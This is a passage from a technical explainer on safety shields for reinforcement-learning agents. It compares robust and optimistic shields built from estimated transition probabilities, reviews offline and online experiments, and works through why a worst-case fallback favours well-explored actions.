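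The problem is worse when the shield compares actions by the ratio of their risks. If scarce data lead to a worst-case risk of at least 0.5 for every action, a robust shield with δ = 0.5 blocks nothing, because no action can be more than twice as risky as the safest one.

With little data, many states have no action that meets the fixed cap in the worst case. The shield then uses the margin κ instead, and the theorem for the fixed cap no longer applies.

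### Learning from a fixed dataset

Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield in offline learning, where the agent can't try out actions and has to learn from existing records. A baseline policy produces these records, and the agent aims to improve on it. The experiments used two learning methods, SPIBB and DUIPI. SPIBB keeps the baseline's behaviour wherever the dataset contains too few examples of an action (at most three in most of the tests), while DUIPI lowers the estimated value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In the shielded versions, neither method may choose a blocked action, and the shield also removes such actions from the baseline.

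| Benchmark | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | reach a goal without entering one of five traps |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | keep a boat near the edge of a waterfall without going over |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole |
| Pacman | about 118,000 | cross a 7 × 7 maze with two ghosts that move at random |

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, evaluated by the average reward over all runs and over the worst ten. With small datasets, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones on both measures. With large datasets, the two usually performed about equally. The effect was largest in Pacman, where the worst ten shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, shielded agents with small datasets learned to avoid the holes but didn't reach the goal. The unshielded agents didn't reach it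 either, and they also took unsafe actions.

These results show that a shield built from limited data can still be useful, but they measure safety only indirectly, through average reward. In all four benchmarks, only unsafe states have a negative reward, so a negative average means that the policy sometimes reaches one. The policy may also do so when the average is positive, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the penalties.

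The relative part of the rule probably accounted for much of the benefit where the shield helped most. In Pacman, the cap θ was 0.01. With δ_T = 0.0001, reducing the half-width to 0.01 takes about 50,000 observations of a single action, and a small dataset has far fewer for most states. In those states, unless the graph alone rules out danger, no action can meet the cap and the shield has to use the margin. The experiments don't separate the two parts, so they don't show how much each contributed.

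With a fixed cap θ on worst-case risk, the shielded baseline did worse in some benchmarks as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues explain that more data narrows the intervals and lowers the worst-case risks, so more actions meet the same θ, including some that lead to a lower reward. They had chosen θ for small datasets and left it unchanged, which made it too loose for large ones.

### Learning the model during training

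Brorholt and colleagues study an agent that starts without data and collects it while learning. The designer knows the graph but not the probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, the method re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield, which applies the two-part rule with θ = 0.05, κ = 0.01 and a lookahead of 100 steps.

The experiments compare several ways of estimating the probabilities. One uses a single estimate per transition, starting from equal probabilities, and another uses Hoeffding intervals. The default method, linearly updating intervals, treats the initial interval as if it came from five to ten earlier observations. If the initial interval were 0 to 1, an outcome that occurs once in 100 tries would get an interval of about 0.009 to 0.1, which is much narrower than Hoeffding's but has no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues test a robust and an optimistic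 shield with both kinds of interval.

They also include an agent without a shield and an "oracle", a shield that uses the true probabilities. They ran every configuration 100 times in five environments. Three are crossroads, gravity and the aircraft task. The other two are "antlion", where an ant has to get around a predator and may slip towards it, and "sinkholes", where the agent has to avoid holes on the way to goals of different value.

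In most environments, the default shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, even though they received a penalty for each violation. In gravity, 99.2% of episodes under their final policies ended in a violation. The robust shield with Hoeffding intervals reduced this to 0.0%, but the average reward fell to −2.56, far below the oracle's 19.86. Even after training, its intervals were sometimes too wide to show that useful actions were safe.

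### Why a familiar route can look safest

The aircraft environment gave the opposite result. The agent has to keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random, and the agent's own aircraft occasionally fails to follow an instruction. The agent with the robust shield earned slightly more reward and took slightly more risk than the agent with the oracle, even though a robust shield should be more cautious because it assumes the worst case for every probability.

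Brorholt and colleagues trace this to the shield's fallback, which compares worst cases when no action meets the cap. The other plane's behaviour takes a lot of data to learn, so the estimates improved more slowly here than in any other environment, and the shield used the fallback most of the time. The agent had visited the profitable states most often, so their intervals were narrow and they looked safer than states it had rarely seen. The shield therefore forced the agent to keep to an imperfect route it had found early in training, even if a safer one existed.

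A simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose the agent can choose between two routes and each choice ends either safely or in a violation. The familiar route has a true risk of 0.08, and the agent has taken it 1,000 times. The new route has a true risk of 0.02, and the agent has taken it ten times without a violation. With the half-widths given earlier, the ranges are:

| Route | True risk | Tries | Best case | Worst case |
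|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.08 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| New | 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 |

Neither route's worst-case risk meets the cap of 0.05, so the shield adds κ = 0.01 to the lower one and allows risks of up to 0.16. This blocks the new route, even though it is four times as safe as the familiar one. The agent keeps taking the familiar route, which narrows that route's interval, while the new route's interval stays as wide as before. After 10,000 tries, the familiar route's worst case is about 0.10, which makes it look even better by comparison. With the same number of tries, the new route's worst case would be about 0.04, which is below the cap.

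Comparing worst cases therefore favors the action with the most data. A fallback that always takes the safest action has the same flaw as the additive margin, since it would also choose the familiar route. Admitting the new route would require a very wide margin, with κ at about 0.55.

An optimistic shield avoids this problem. The best-case estimates for both routes are below 0.05, so it allows both. If the agent keeps taking the familiar route, that route's best-case estimate rises to about 0.06 after 10,000 tries, and the shield blocks it. An estimate that is too pessimistic keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. When an estimate is too optimistic, the agent keeps trying the action and the data eventually correct the estimate, but the agent has to run into real dangers to learn about them.

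The results of a test of how often to update the shield are consistent with this explanation. Each cell gives the average reward and the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

| Episodes between updates | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
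| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Updating the shield more often did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, the agent was least safe with the most frequent updates, probably because the first update then relied on only 250 episodes and committed the agent to whatever route it had found. Agents in antlion and sinkholes were also less safe with updates every 250 or 500 episodes than with less frequent ones. In gravity, the most frequent updates produced the safest agent but also the lowest reward. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best.

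### Exploring outside the shield

At the start of training, the robust shield has no data on any action, so nearly all actions look unsafe and it relies on the margin. It may then restrict the agent very little, because worst-case risks close to 1 are all within 0.01 of each other. The first update usually changes the shield a lot. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward dropped at that update and recovered as the agent adapted.

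Brorholt and colleagues also mapped which states an agent visited in the antlion environment over 10,000 episodes. With robust shields based on intervals, the agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths. With shields based on single estimates, it hardly left the area around the start. The unshielded agent and the agent with the oracle explored more widely around their routes. The maps show one run per method, so they only illustrate the problem.

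As a remedy, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, it has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Otherwise it takes the best action the shield allows. When they restricted the random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once it had one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in antlion and gravity the restriction kept the agent from finding better ones.

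The drawback is that the shield no longer protects the agent at every step. The chance of at least one unprotected random choice is 99.4% in a 100-step episode and 64% in the 20-step aircraft task. Not all of these choices are dangerous, and the final policy doesn't include them. But any guarantee that depends on the agent taking only allowed actions does not hold during training, when the agent explores the most.

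Random choices are also an inefficient way to test a longer detour. If the detour requires three blocked actions in a row and each state has four actions, the agent follows it with probability (0.05/4)³, or about twice in a million attempts. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring actions the agent has rarely tried, or starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time.

Brorholt and colleagues point out that their shield doesn't distinguish between actions known to be risky and actions with too little data. The best-case risk in the interval MDP makes this distinction possible. If even the best-case risk exceeds the cap, the action is too dangerous (as long as the intervals are correct), and there is little reason to try it again. If only the worst-case risk exceeds the cap, the action may be safe. A designer could therefore limit the random choices to actions whose best-case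 risk is within θ. In the example with two routes, the agent could keep testing the new route, but after 10,000 tries it would no longer take the familiar one at random.
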